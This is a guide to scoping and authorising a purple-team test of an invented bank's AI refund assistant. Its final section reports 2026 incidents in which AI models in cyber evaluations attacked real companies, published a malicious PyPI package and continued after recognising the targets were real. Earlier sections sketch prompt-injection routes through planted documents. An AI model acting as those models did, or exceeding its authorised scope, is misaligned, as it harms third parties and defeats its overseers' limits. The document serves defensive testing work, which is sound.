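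The data section covers what the testers may see, where they keep it and when they delete it. Test transcripts are sensitive because they contain working attacks and may contain real customers' details. The scope should also state whether testers may send transcripts to an outside AI service for scoring, since someone may otherwise do so without thinking of it as sharing data.

Dates should specify hours and weekends, because staffing varies. They also determine how long the bank must keep its logs. If it deletes them after 30 days, it will lose the records of the first attacks in the first week of the joint work, when the two teams need them.

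### Stop conditions and evidence

A good stop condition specifies something the tester can see and a person to call. "If a real customer's name appears in your conversation, stop all work on that flag and call the control team" is much easier to follow than "Stop if there is undue risk", which leaves the tester to decide what counts as undue. Some conditions should pause one flag and others the whole test. All of them depend on somebody noticing, so the bank needs technical limits too.

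The evidence section lists the records that each attempt must produce. OWASP recommends logs of the prompt at every stage, including before and after the document search, that nobody can alter. The record also includes the red team's timestamped notes and the blue team's alerts and decisions. Failed attempts need the same records as successful ones, because a failure may be the only sign that a particular defence works. The Commission's rules likewise require the testers' report to cover failed attack paths.

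### Annex II as a model

Annex II of the Commission's regulation lists the contents of a scope document for a regulated financial firm. The annex is less than a page long and makes a good template for an AI system's scope document. The middle column below shows how the invented bank might fill it in.

| Annex II field | The bank's entry | What an AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| All critical or important functions, with reasons for including or excluding each | Refunds and account questions are in. Mortgage advice is out because another team tests it | Kinds of bad output that the test ignores |
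| ICT systems that support each function | Assistant, document store, refund tool | Model version, system prompt, filters, memory, tool permissions |
| Whether each system is outsourced, and to whom | An outside company runs the model | Who can change the model, and how much notice they give |
| Jurisdictions in which the firm uses the system | Three EU countries | Languages, since a filter may work worse in some of them |
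| Preliminary flags, each with the security aspect it covers | Undeserved refund: integrity | What counts as a capture when answers vary from run to run |

The first row is the most worth copying, because people rarely write down why they left something out. A manager who reads the clean report six months later may then assume it covered mortgages.

The four security aspects are confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability. The bank's data flag falls under confidentiality, while the refund and the planted document fall under integrity. The bank has no flag for availability, although the threat intelligence report in a regulated test must include a scenario that covers it. The bank is testing voluntarily and doesn't want to overload an assistant that real customers are using, so leaving availability out is defensible as long as the bank states the reason in the scope.

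Annex II has no fields for the attacker, the methods or the schedule. The Commission puts those in the red team's test plan, which Annex IV describes. A large bank may need both documents, but for a test of one assistant, a single page is easier to keep consistent. Neither annex has a field for the decision or the claim, so a bank that copied both could still run a well-organised test that settles neither.

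Under the Commission's rules, the firm's management body must approve the scope document. For a voluntary test of one assistant, the bank probably needs only the signature of whoever is responsible for the refund decision, but outside companies whose systems are involved must also consent.

### What the main guides ask for

OWASP's 2025 guide is the broadest. It recommends listing the precise models and systems under test, the types of test and any explicit exclusions, and setting rules of engagement on matters such as tools, data, emergencies and rollback. It favours first testing applications that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and the bank's assistant does all three.

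The OWASP guide has two drawbacks for a purple team. It makes testing of detection and response optional (the scope "may include" it), but that testing is the main purpose of a purple-team engagement. Its checklists are also so long that they could take a year to work through. OWASP calls the guide an introductory primer.

The project page for OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a newer document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, version 1.0, which has an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, teams begin by setting objectives, gathering the right skills and agreeing the rules of engagement. In the last phase, they pair each confirmed attack with something that would detect it, which suits a purple team much better than the older guide does. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so a bank that uses it should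 note which edition it followed.

Huang's guide, which the Cloud Security Alliance released in May 2025, covers 12 categories of threat for systems that act with tools, including misuse of permissions, tampering with memory, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. One category, "checker out of the loop", matters a good deal for the bank because it covers whether the people who are supposed to intervene get an alert in time, with enough detail to act on. The guide leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed repairs, so the bank has to choose its targets by other means. Huang also warns that some of the methods are emerging practice and not yet established standards.

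UK AISI offers the best guidance on the claim, for the reasons above. It also acknowledges that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical, which supports the bank's plan to test its filters separately. Microsoft's report on red teaming 100 products is useful for correcting scopes that name only a model, because Microsoft's testers attack the whole system as an attacker would find it.

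Following every guide in full would take far longer than the test, so the bank could reasonably take its layout from Annex II, its claim from UK AISI and its questions about tools from the Cloud Security Alliance, then check for gaps against OWASP's lists.

### The live system or a copy

Under the Commission's rules, testers attack live systems. The preamble lists the dangers as outages, crashes, damaged systems, and lost, altered or disclosed data. The control team also has to consider harm from the defenders' reactions. At the bank, a reviewer who spots a planted receipt might switch off uploads, which would stop every customer with a genuine receipt from submitting it.

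A copy avoids most of this. The red team can repeat an attack hundreds of times, reset the memory between attempts and plant whatever it likes. OWASP recommends test environments that closely resemble the real deployment, with different kinds of users and patterns of use. That is harder than it sounds, and a copy of an AI assistant can mislead in ways that are easy to miss:

- The copy's document store may hold 500 files where the live one holds two million. A planted file has less competition in the search, so the attack looks easier than it is.
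- Engineers often log far more on a test system. In the joint session, the blue team may find evidence that the live system would never have recorded.
- The copy's refund tool may be a dummy that accepts everything, which hides any checks the real payment system makes.
- Alerts from the copy may go to an empty inbox. Nobody has 150 other alerts to clear at the same time.

The last point is decisive for the secret phase, because a copy has no busy reviewers to test.

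The bank should therefore use both the copy and the live assistant. The red team rehearses on the copy, where it can remove anything that might hurt a real customer, and then runs a few attacks on the live assistant using test accounts. It has to keep the two sets of results separate. The live success rate will be higher than an average fraudster's because the red team has already dropped the attacks that failed in rehearsal.

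### Common mistakes

Some scoping errors leave recognisable traces in the results, so it is worth checking for them before anyone draws conclusions.

| Error in the scope | What it looks like in the results |
|---|---|
| The claim is vague | A list of findings, and a long argument over whether the assistant passed |
| The scope gives the model's name but no version | Success rates jump from one day to the next, and nobody can explain why |
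| Test accounts bypass the filters | No filter alerts at all, so the defenders look blind |
| Test accounts have staff privileges | Attacks work that no customer could carry out |
| The flag has no clear proof | Many "partial successes", such as refunds that the assistant promised but never paid |
| The scope forbids the likeliest route, such as uploads | An excellent result that says little about real attackers |
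| Reviewers are outside the scope | Plenty of alerts and no record of what anyone did about them |
| Nobody resets the assistant's memory | Later attempts go better or worse than early ones for no visible reason |

These traces can have other causes. If there are no filter alerts, the accounts might be bypassing the filter, or the filter might be bad. One message that the filter should certainly catch, sent from a test account, will usually show which is true.

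### The bank's scope on one page

The bank plans 40 attempts on the live assistant. An attempt is one conversation, however many messages it takes, or one planted document and the question meant to retrieve it. The red team prepares 20 attacks and tries each twice, because an attack that fails once may work the next time. Forty attempts are enough to find routes into the system, but too few to measure success rates precisely.

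| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the assistant may keep paying refunds of up to €100 without staff approval. Head of customer operations decides by 18 December 2026 |
| Decision rule | If one undeserved refund goes out and no reviewer notices within an hour, refunds above €20 go to staff until the bank has fixed the problem |
| Claim | No customer can capture any of the three flags. If one does, a reviewer closes the route within an hour |
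| System | Live assistant, release 7.3. Model version of 14 September. System prompt 31. Input filter 12 and output filter 9, both blocking. No memory between conversations |
| Documents and tools | Fee schedules, product terms, customer uploads. Document search. Refund tool, up to €100, on a service account that can pay any customer |
| People | Fraud reviewers on all shifts, without notice |
| Attacker | Fraudster with a genuine account and no inside help. List of tools available after one week without progress |
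| Flag 1: data (12 attempts) | The assistant shows one test customer the invented balance of another |
| Flag 2: refund (16 attempts) | Money that the bank does not owe arrives in a test account |
| Flag 3: planted document (12 attempts) | A test customer asks an ordinary question and gets the false answer from a document that another test customer uploaded |
| Permitted | Misleading messages, conversations that build up gradually, instructions in uploaded files. Rehearsal on the copy |
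| Forbidden | Flooding the assistant, deceiving staff outside the chat, attacking the model provider, using real customers' accounts |
| Limits on harm | Planted documents concern only a discontinued savings plan that the test customers hold. Refund losses of at most €1,600, which the red team returns |
| Data | Transcripts stay on the bank's systems. Only the control team and red team read them until the joint phase. Deletion after the retest |
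| Dates | Secret phase 2–27 November, two attempts per working day on average, louder in the last week. Joint phase 30 November–11 December |
| Stop one flag | Real customer data appears, or a planted document reaches a real customer |
| Stop everything | A real attack begins, a payment goes to a real customer, or the control team lead says so |
| Evidence | Full model input and output, retrieved passages, tool calls, filter scores, versions, alerts, reviewers' decisions and testers' notes. The bank keeps logs until the retest ends |
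| Left out | Mortgage advice, which another team tests. Availability, because of the risk to customers |

The savings plan in flag 3 is a compromise. Hardly any real customers will ask about it, which limits the harm, but it also means the planted document competes with few others in the search. A success would show that the route exists, but not how easily an attacker could change the answer to a popular question about card fees. The red team can study that on the copy if somebody fills its document store properly.

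The scope page will probably need to change before the engagement ends. In the second week, for example, the red team might notice that the assistant can also update a customer's postal address, a tool nobody had listed. A changed address could be worth far more than €100 to a fraudster, since new bank cards arrive by post. The testers should report the tool but not use it until the control team lead has approved adding it to the scope. Under the Commission's rules, the authority's test managers would also have to agree to any change to the target systems or flags in an approved test plan.

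## Getting permission from everyone whose systems are touched

The bank can authorise tests of its own systems, including attempts to deceive its assistant, but it can't authorise attacks on the several other companies the assistant depends on. When a tester uploads a forged receipt and asks for €90, the message passes through servers the bank rents from a cloud host. A model provider's computers generate the reply, another supplier's software searches the documents, and a payment processor moves the money.

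Testers can be jailed if the wrong owner authorises their work. In 2019, the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses, including by trying to get in at night. Sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire testers inside a county courthouse, even though the testers had a letter from the state. The sheriff argued that the state couldn't authorise a break-in because the county owned the building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

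### Who can consent to what

| Party | What it can permit | What it cannot permit |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, which deploys the assistant | Attacks on its assistant, filters, document store and refund tool, and unannounced tests of its staff | Attacks on its suppliers' own systems |
| Model provider | Prompts that its terms forbid, and special treatment of the test accounts | Attacks on the bank's tools, or access to other customers' data |
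| Cloud host | Tests of the servers that the bank rents | Attacks on the host's management systems or on other tenants |
| Owners of connected tools and data sources | Test traffic to their service, such as refunds based on false claims | Effects further along, for instance at a customer's other bank |
| People responsible for personal data | Limited handling of real customers' data, if there is a legal ground for it | Browsing through customers' conversations because it is convenient |

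The control team has to find out who these companies are without asking the assistant's engineers. An EU bank can look them up in the register of technology supplier contracts that DORA requires it to keep. If the bank bought the model through its cloud host, the terms of both the host and the model's developer may apply, and the bank should check with both.

The red team can design the test to need fewer permissions. The test accounts should all be at the bank being tested, because a refund sent to an account at another bank may lead that bank's fraud staff to investigate. But if the red team uses a language model to write its attacks, it also needs to comply with that model's terms. This may add a company to the list, because the model's provider may not be the one that supplies the assistant.

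Personal data is different because nobody at the bank can consent on a customer's behalf. Under EU data protection law, the bank needs a legal ground for letting testers see real customers' data, and a contract with any outside testers who handle it. The data protection officer advises on this but doesn't grant permission. Using data from invented customers avoids most of the problem. In some countries a works council, which represents employees, also has a say in how the bank monitors its reviewers. The bank can reach a single agreement with the council that covers unannounced tests in general, without giving dates.

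Each request for permission tells another person about a secret test. The European Commission's rules therefore require secrecy arrangements for suppliers' staff as well as the firm's own. It is better still if the supplier's contract already grants permission, because the control team then doesn't have to ask anyone. DORA requires such a clause in contracts for critical or important functions, under which the supplier must cooperate in threat-led tests. A customer chat may not count as one of these functions, so the bank should check whether its contract includes the clause.

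### What authorisation does in law

The invented bank operates in three EU countries, but its model provider may be American and its testers may work from London, so EU, US and UK law could all apply.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed "authorized access", and thereby obtain information. Other parts of the Act cover access with intent to defraud, and sending code or commands to damage a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use that database, though not for that purpose. A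 permission letter should therefore name the areas that testers may enter.

Testers without permission depend largely on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security. The policy gives testers no defence in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing them.

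In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, where the person intends this or is reckless about it. There is no offence if someone entitled to consent has done so. The Act has no public-interest defence, so good intentions are not enough without that consent.

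The government plans to change part of this. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Katz, speaking for the government in the House of Lords on 4 March 2026, saying that it was developing a limited defence to section 1 for trusted researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the King's Speech that May placed the reform in a new National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, the main group lobbying for the change, still called that bill forthcoming in a later update, *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. Anyone planning a test for November 2026 should work from the 1990 text.

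**European Union.** Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. It also covers interference with systems and data. The owner or another right holder of the system, or of part of it, can give authorisation. According to the preamble, the directive isn't meant to impose criminal liability on someone whom a company assigns to test its security, or on someone whose only wrong is to breach terms of service. But each country has its own version, so the bank's lawyers have to check three criminal codes.

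Portugal went further in 2025 and protected some research that nobody had authorised. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists several of the conditions: researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, and must not install malware. Within 10 days of a vulnerability being repaired, they must also delete any data they obtained. These terms are sensible for testers who have permission, too.

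### When a prompt does the damage

Legislators wrote these offences mainly with break-ins in mind, but a fraudster who talks the assistant into something uses only a chat window he is allowed to use.

Suppose someone gets a bank's AI assistant to show him another customer's balance. If the assistant can read every customer's records and the only safeguard is a system prompt instruction to keep them private, it is unclear whether the balance was "off limits" in the US Supreme Court's sense. A prosecutor would argue that he obviously had no right to see it. The defence would answer that the bank had given the assistant access to the database and that an instruction to a model is not a barrier. It is similarly unclear whether a model's tendency to refuse such requests counts as a "security measure" under EU law. The wording of British law fits better, since typing a prompt does make a computer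 perform a function, but the prosecutor must still prove that he knew the access was unauthorised.

Lying to the assistant to get an undeserved refund is easier to classify because it is fraud. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine that responds without human help. A letter that permits testers only "access to computer systems" doesn't cover lying to the assistant or taking the money, so the bank should agree to both in writing.

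A tester who plants a document may affect an account they never touch. When another customer asks a question, the assistant can follow the instruction in the document using its own access rights. The authorisation letter should therefore permit the expected effects of an attack as well as the upload that starts it.

A jailbreak that produces nothing worse than an insult is probably not a computer crime, although it may well breach the provider's terms. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is illegal no matter who gives permission, unless the law makes a specific exception for testers.

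### Provider terms and safe harbours

For everyday testing, the model provider's terms may matter more than criminal law, because a provider can close an account without going to court. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited users from bypassing its products' guardrails to get harmful output, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, unless Anthropic had approved it. OpenAI's terms have also banned users from bypassing its protective measures. Cloud hosts tend to be more permissive; Amazon and Microsoft have for years let customers test systems they rent without asking first, within published limits that rule out flooding a service with traffic. All these terms change, so the control team should file a dated copy of each and check for changes the week before the test.

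Outside researchers have a harder time getting permission than the bank, since they have no contract to negotiate. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account termination. They think the most important condition is that companies shouldn't decide what counts as good faith at their "sole discretion", as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. That seems right, because otherwise a company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

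Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass a report to everyone the flaw affects. The last proposal would help a purple team, because a weakness it finds in the bank's assistant may also exist in other products built on the same model, and the bank has no way to contact their owners. The permission letter should at least state whether the testers may report such a weakness to the model provider.

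HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research in 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms. But the promise covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, testers would gain no protection against action by the model provider.

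The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories that provide the most capable models not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions. For example, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model or misuse confidential user data. The code is voluntary, and the commitment covers people who evaluate the model itself, so a bank's red team shouldn't assume that it qualifies.

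### The fear that real attackers would claim the exemption

Criminals may try to use any exemption. Members of the House of Lords debated this in March 2026, when Lord Clement-Jones proposed a defence for acts necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Lord Fuller, who is responsible for IT security in his own business, called the amendment a hackers' charter. Parallel Parliament records that he feared it would give malicious hackers a ready excuse, and that people could use AI to automate attacks on a huge scale and call it research. Baroness Coffey accepted the part on preventing crime but thought that people already use "public interest" to justify too much.

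One reply is that the amendment would have made defendants prove the defence, which a fraudster who kept the refund and told nobody would struggle to do. The government's plan is also narrower. According to Lord Clement-Jones, whose speech is in Parallel Parliament, the government's policy paper would require chartered-level accreditation and limit researchers to non-intrusive activity. Researchers would also have to report a flaw to the system's owner as soon as practicable, and could not request or demand payment for doing so.

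Lord Clement-Jones objected that these conditions would exclude experienced people without the right credentials and threaten the market in paid flaw reports. He also pointed out that it can be hard to work out who owns a system, so researchers could breach the reporting duty by accident. An executive at the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need automated red-teaming at machine speed, and that the 1990 Act was not designed for it. Her company would benefit from a looser law, but her point is fair. Lord Fuller worries about the same automation. Limits on harm and volume would probably address his concern better than a ban on unauthorised research, which criminals would ignore.

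Prosecutorial guidance is the main alternative to a statutory defence. A British minister said in 2024 that most like-minded countries preferred it, and gave the US policy as an example (Parallel Parliament, *Computer Systems*, 2024). CyberUp counts the United States among the countries that already protect researchers, so the two sides partly disagree about whether a prosecutor's promise is enough. It may not be enough for a tester who has a lot to lose financially.

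None of this would help the bank's red team much, so it still needs consent from everyone whose systems it touches. Its attacks are intrusive by design and would probably fall outside the government's planned defence. That defence also applies only to section 1, and a planted document that changes the assistant's answers may come under section 3. In TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a minister promises strong safeguards against misuse, which makes a much broader exemption unlikely.

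### The provider's abuse monitoring

Many model providers watch for abuse and suspend accounts that look malicious, and a red team's messages are meant to look malicious. A suspension stops the test, but if the provider exempts the testers, the bank won't know whether the provider would have stopped a real attacker.

The testers use bank customer accounts, but the provider may see only one customer, the bank. If the provider suspended the bank, it would stop the test and also shut down the assistant for everyone, at 200,000 conversations a day. Some providers accept a scrambled identifier for each end user, which lets them block one person without affecting the rest. Before anyone sends an attack, the control team should check whether the assistant sends these identifiers.

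| Arrangement | What the bank learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption: monitoring ignores the test accounts | How the bank's own defences perform | The attack looks easier than it would be for a fraudster |
| Marker known only to a contact at the provider: monitoring works normally, and the contact holds back any suspension | What the bank's defences do, and when the provider would have acted | The contact tips off colleagues, or acts too late |
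| No exemption | Whether the provider really suspends an attacker | The test ends early, or the assistant goes offline |

Suppose the provider would block a user after six suspicious attempts, and the red team gets its first undeserved refund on attempt 14. With a full exemption, the report shows a successful theft but not that the fraudster would have needed a second account. With no exemption, the testers lose the account after attempt 6. They can switch to another, as a fraudster might, but they will soon run out, and the bank may never find out that the refund tool was open to attack. With the marker, the contact records when the block would have happened and lets the testers continue, so the bank learns about both the block and the weakness in the refund tool.

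The marker, like the control team's record of test conversations, stays out of the messages. It can be a list of the test accounts' scrambled identifiers, which the contact keeps separate from the monitoring system. The provider's software and analysts handle the traffic as usual, but any decision to suspend a test account goes to the contact first. Under the European Commission's definition, a control team can include suppliers' staff, so the contact can formally join the team and accept the same duty of secrecy.

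This is the best arrangement for the live attempts, if the provider agrees. A large provider may refuse to set up a special process for one bank and 40 conversations. The bank could then ask only for protection from suspension, with the provider leaving every other safeguard on and handing over the monitoring records afterwards. Full exemption suits rehearsals on the copy, where the red team isn't measuring the provider's response.

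The provider may never react, because its monitoring probably looks for things like malware and weapons advice, not a polite request to refund a €90 purchase. In that case, the bank at least learns from the marker that it can't count on the provider to catch this kind of fraud.

### The authorisation letter

The letter proves that the testers have permission. It refers to the scope for the details and should fit on one page, because the person reading it may be a police officer or a worried engineer at a supplier. For the bank, it could read:

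> The bank authorises the people named below to attack its customer assistant between 2 November and 11 December 2026, within the attached scope. They may make false statements to the assistant, upload misleading documents and receive refunds that the bank does not owe, up to €1,600 in total. This letter covers the bank's own systems. The bank's suppliers state what they permit in the attached letters. Anyone who wants to check this letter can call the bank's switchboard at any hour and ask for the control team lead, who can withdraw this permission by phone.

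The authorisation letter directs readers to the switchboard because a real thief could print a letter with an accomplice's number on it. Switchboard staff need to know whom to call at night, but they don't need to know the reason. The letter's dates cover the joint phase because the testers will repeat attacks then. A later retest needs a new letter. If the red team uses software to run attacks, the letter should name the person who operates it.

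Whoever signs must have the power to bind the bank. The head of customer operations can decide whether automatic refunds continue, but may not be able to authorise payments that the bank doesn't owe, so a board member or the chief legal officer should sign too. Suppliers must also sign, because silence or a friendly email from a supplier's sales department doesn't count as consent. All signatures must predate the first attempt.

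Another reason for lawyers to see the letter is that people who sue over an AI system's output may demand the company's red-team records, as the law firm CMS warns in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*. Whether legal privilege protects those records could depend on whether the testing was part of preparing legal advice, and CMS says there are no guarantees. It recommends clarifying whether privilege applies before the test. The team should still keep good records, because a purple-team exercise is nearly useless without them.

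### Choosing testers and getting sign-off

Permission also depends on who the testers are, because the letter lets them try to take the bank's money. For regulated tests, Article 7(1)(a) to (f) of the European Commission's regulation sets minimum requirements for external testers and threat intelligence providers. One company can do both jobs if it keeps the two groups of staff separate.

| Requirement | External testers | Threat-intelligence provider |
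|---|---|---|
| Documents | Detailed CV and copies of suitable certifications | The same |
| Insurance | Full professional indemnity cover, including misconduct and negligence | The same |
| References | At least five from earlier tests | At least three |
| Team | A manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each | A manager with five years' experience and at least one other person with two |
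| Combined record | At least five earlier assignments | At least three |
| Independence | Separate from any colleagues who supply intelligence for the same test | No blue-team work at the same time for the firm or the suppliers involved, and no reporting line to the testers |

The regulation also lists the skills a red team should have, including social engineering, physical break-ins and writing exploits, but it doesn't mention language models. A team could meet every requirement without ever having attacked an AI assistant, so the bank should ask for at least one person who has. Specialists in AI testing may not qualify, because few have five references. In exceptional circumstances, Article 7(2) lets a firm hire testers who miss some of these requirements, if it takes measures to reduce the risk and records them. The invented bank isn't bound by the rules and could pair two AI specialists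 with an experienced manager.

The bank should read the insurance certificate closely to find out whether the policy covers money that the assistant sends to the wrong person, and losses at the model provider or payment processor. An insurer that wrote the policy for network tests may not have considered either.

Under Article 9, a regulated test goes through these approvals before the attack phase:

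1. The authority notifies the firm that it must run a test. Within three months, the firm sends a project charter, the control team lead's contact details, its plans for testers and communication, and a code name.
2. The authority validates this information, and the firm then sets up its control team, whose composition the authority also has to validate.
3. Within six months of the notification, the firm submits its scope document, which its management body has to approve. The authority then approves it too.
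4. The control team consults the authority's test managers on the risks and how to manage them.
5. Before it signs a contract with outside testers, the control team gives the test managers evidence that they meet the requirements. If the authority thinks they don't, the firm can't hire them.

Article 11 also requires both the control team and the authority to approve the red team's test plan. None of these steps replaces a supplier's consent. Article 7 bans testers from bringing systems into the test without authorisation.

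The bank can use a shorter approval chain for its voluntary test. The control team lead lists the suppliers from the register, and a lawyer checks each contract and requests any missing permission. The data protection officer reviews the plan for handling transcripts. The control team then checks the testers' references and insurance, and the two signatories sign last, with the suppliers' letters in front of them. If the payment processor hasn't replied by 2 November, the red team can start on the data flag and leave refunds until it does.

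## Keeping the test inside its limits

The bank now has a scope page and a signed letter. The scope forbids the red team from using real customers' accounts and caps refund losses at €1,600. A human tester will read those terms and generally keep to them, but the refund tool enforces neither limit, since it runs on a service account that can pay any customer. If the red team automates its attacks, the software may also do things the control team didn't expect.

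In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed inside simulated networks. All four developers had used test environments from Irregular, a security firm that assesses models before release. These were capability tests, meant to measure how well the AI could attack invented targets. The bank's purple-team exercise instead tests whether anyone notices an attack on its AI system.

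The lessons on scope still apply, because the limits failed for reasons that have little to do with who was attacking whom. The instructions described a sealed network, the real network was open, and nobody checked or watched closely enough to find out. A red team that automates its attacks could easily end up in the same position. The bank's assistant could also take a test beyond its limits by following instructions from a planted document in a real customer's conversation.

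### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

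In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

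In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the machine was real.

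Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That was a different kind of failure, in which the models broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online and found the three incidents in six of them.

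By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three victims. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. So a control team can't treat a lack of outside complaints as evidence that its test stayed within its limits.

The count of three was also too low. In September, Anthropic reported an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to exit the task without success. It then found a third party's machine online, gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information.

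The July review had missed this because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant runs overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then ran a much cruder search over about 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The second search is more convincing, mainly because it started from traces in the records rather than a judgement about which runs could have had a connection.

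### How much was the model's fault?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew part of this assessment. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it faults them for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

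Part of the evidence comes from replays of the incidents. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better than Mythos 5, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

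Anthropic also built new exercises on the same pattern, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In the replicated capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replica was in fact a simulation, and the newer models said so before doing any harm. Even so, a 30% rate is far too high to rely on the tester's good judgement as the only safeguard.

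METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents by that date, so most of what is known about their causes still comes from the companies involved.

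### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's own account, concentrates on the exercise whose invented name matched a real domain. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular usually checks that an invented name doesn't match a real company or website, but the check missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed within them.

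Such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to spot because the exercises themselves call for hacking, so most monitoring tools flag nearly everything the model does. Irregular has promised to recheck names before every run, document each set-up more clearly with its customers, and have people review more of what the models do. It also plans a white paper on good practice.

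The other developers' incidents look similar, from what has been described so far. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had also been told they had no internet access, and that they attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Meta confirmed in August that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of Meta's models. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May. According to her report, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July.

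Constantin sees this more as a failure of supplier management than as four laboratories losing control of their models. That is probably right about the open connection. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore, a security adviser at ESET, similarly calls the Anthropic case a "clear design fault" in how people gave the models access. But neither Constantin nor Moore explains why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

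Irregular's description of a single issue in a single scenario also seems too simple. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one of them involved a shared name. Correcting the name would have protected that company but not the 15 systems that ran the package. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, adds that Irregular declined to tell him whether any other clients were affected. He also points out that Irregular's claim that no "sophisticated cyber action" took place conflicts with Anthropic's description of the lengths Mythos 5 went to.

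### Controls that would have helped

No single control would have dealt with all of these failures, and some obvious controls would have helped less than they seem to.

| Control | What it would have caught | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check every network path before the start | The open connection in all four Anthropic incidents | A path that someone opens after the check |
| Compare invented names with real ones before each run | The attacks on the company with the shared name | Attacks on anyone else, as in the PyPI case |
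| Tell automated testers what is out of scope | Perhaps Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorisation | Models that reason their way around the limit |
| Enforce the limits outside the tester's control | Every attack on a real system, even with a misleading prompt | Harm that arrives by a permitted route |
| Watch logs live | Runs that went wrong over many hours | Damage that takes seconds |
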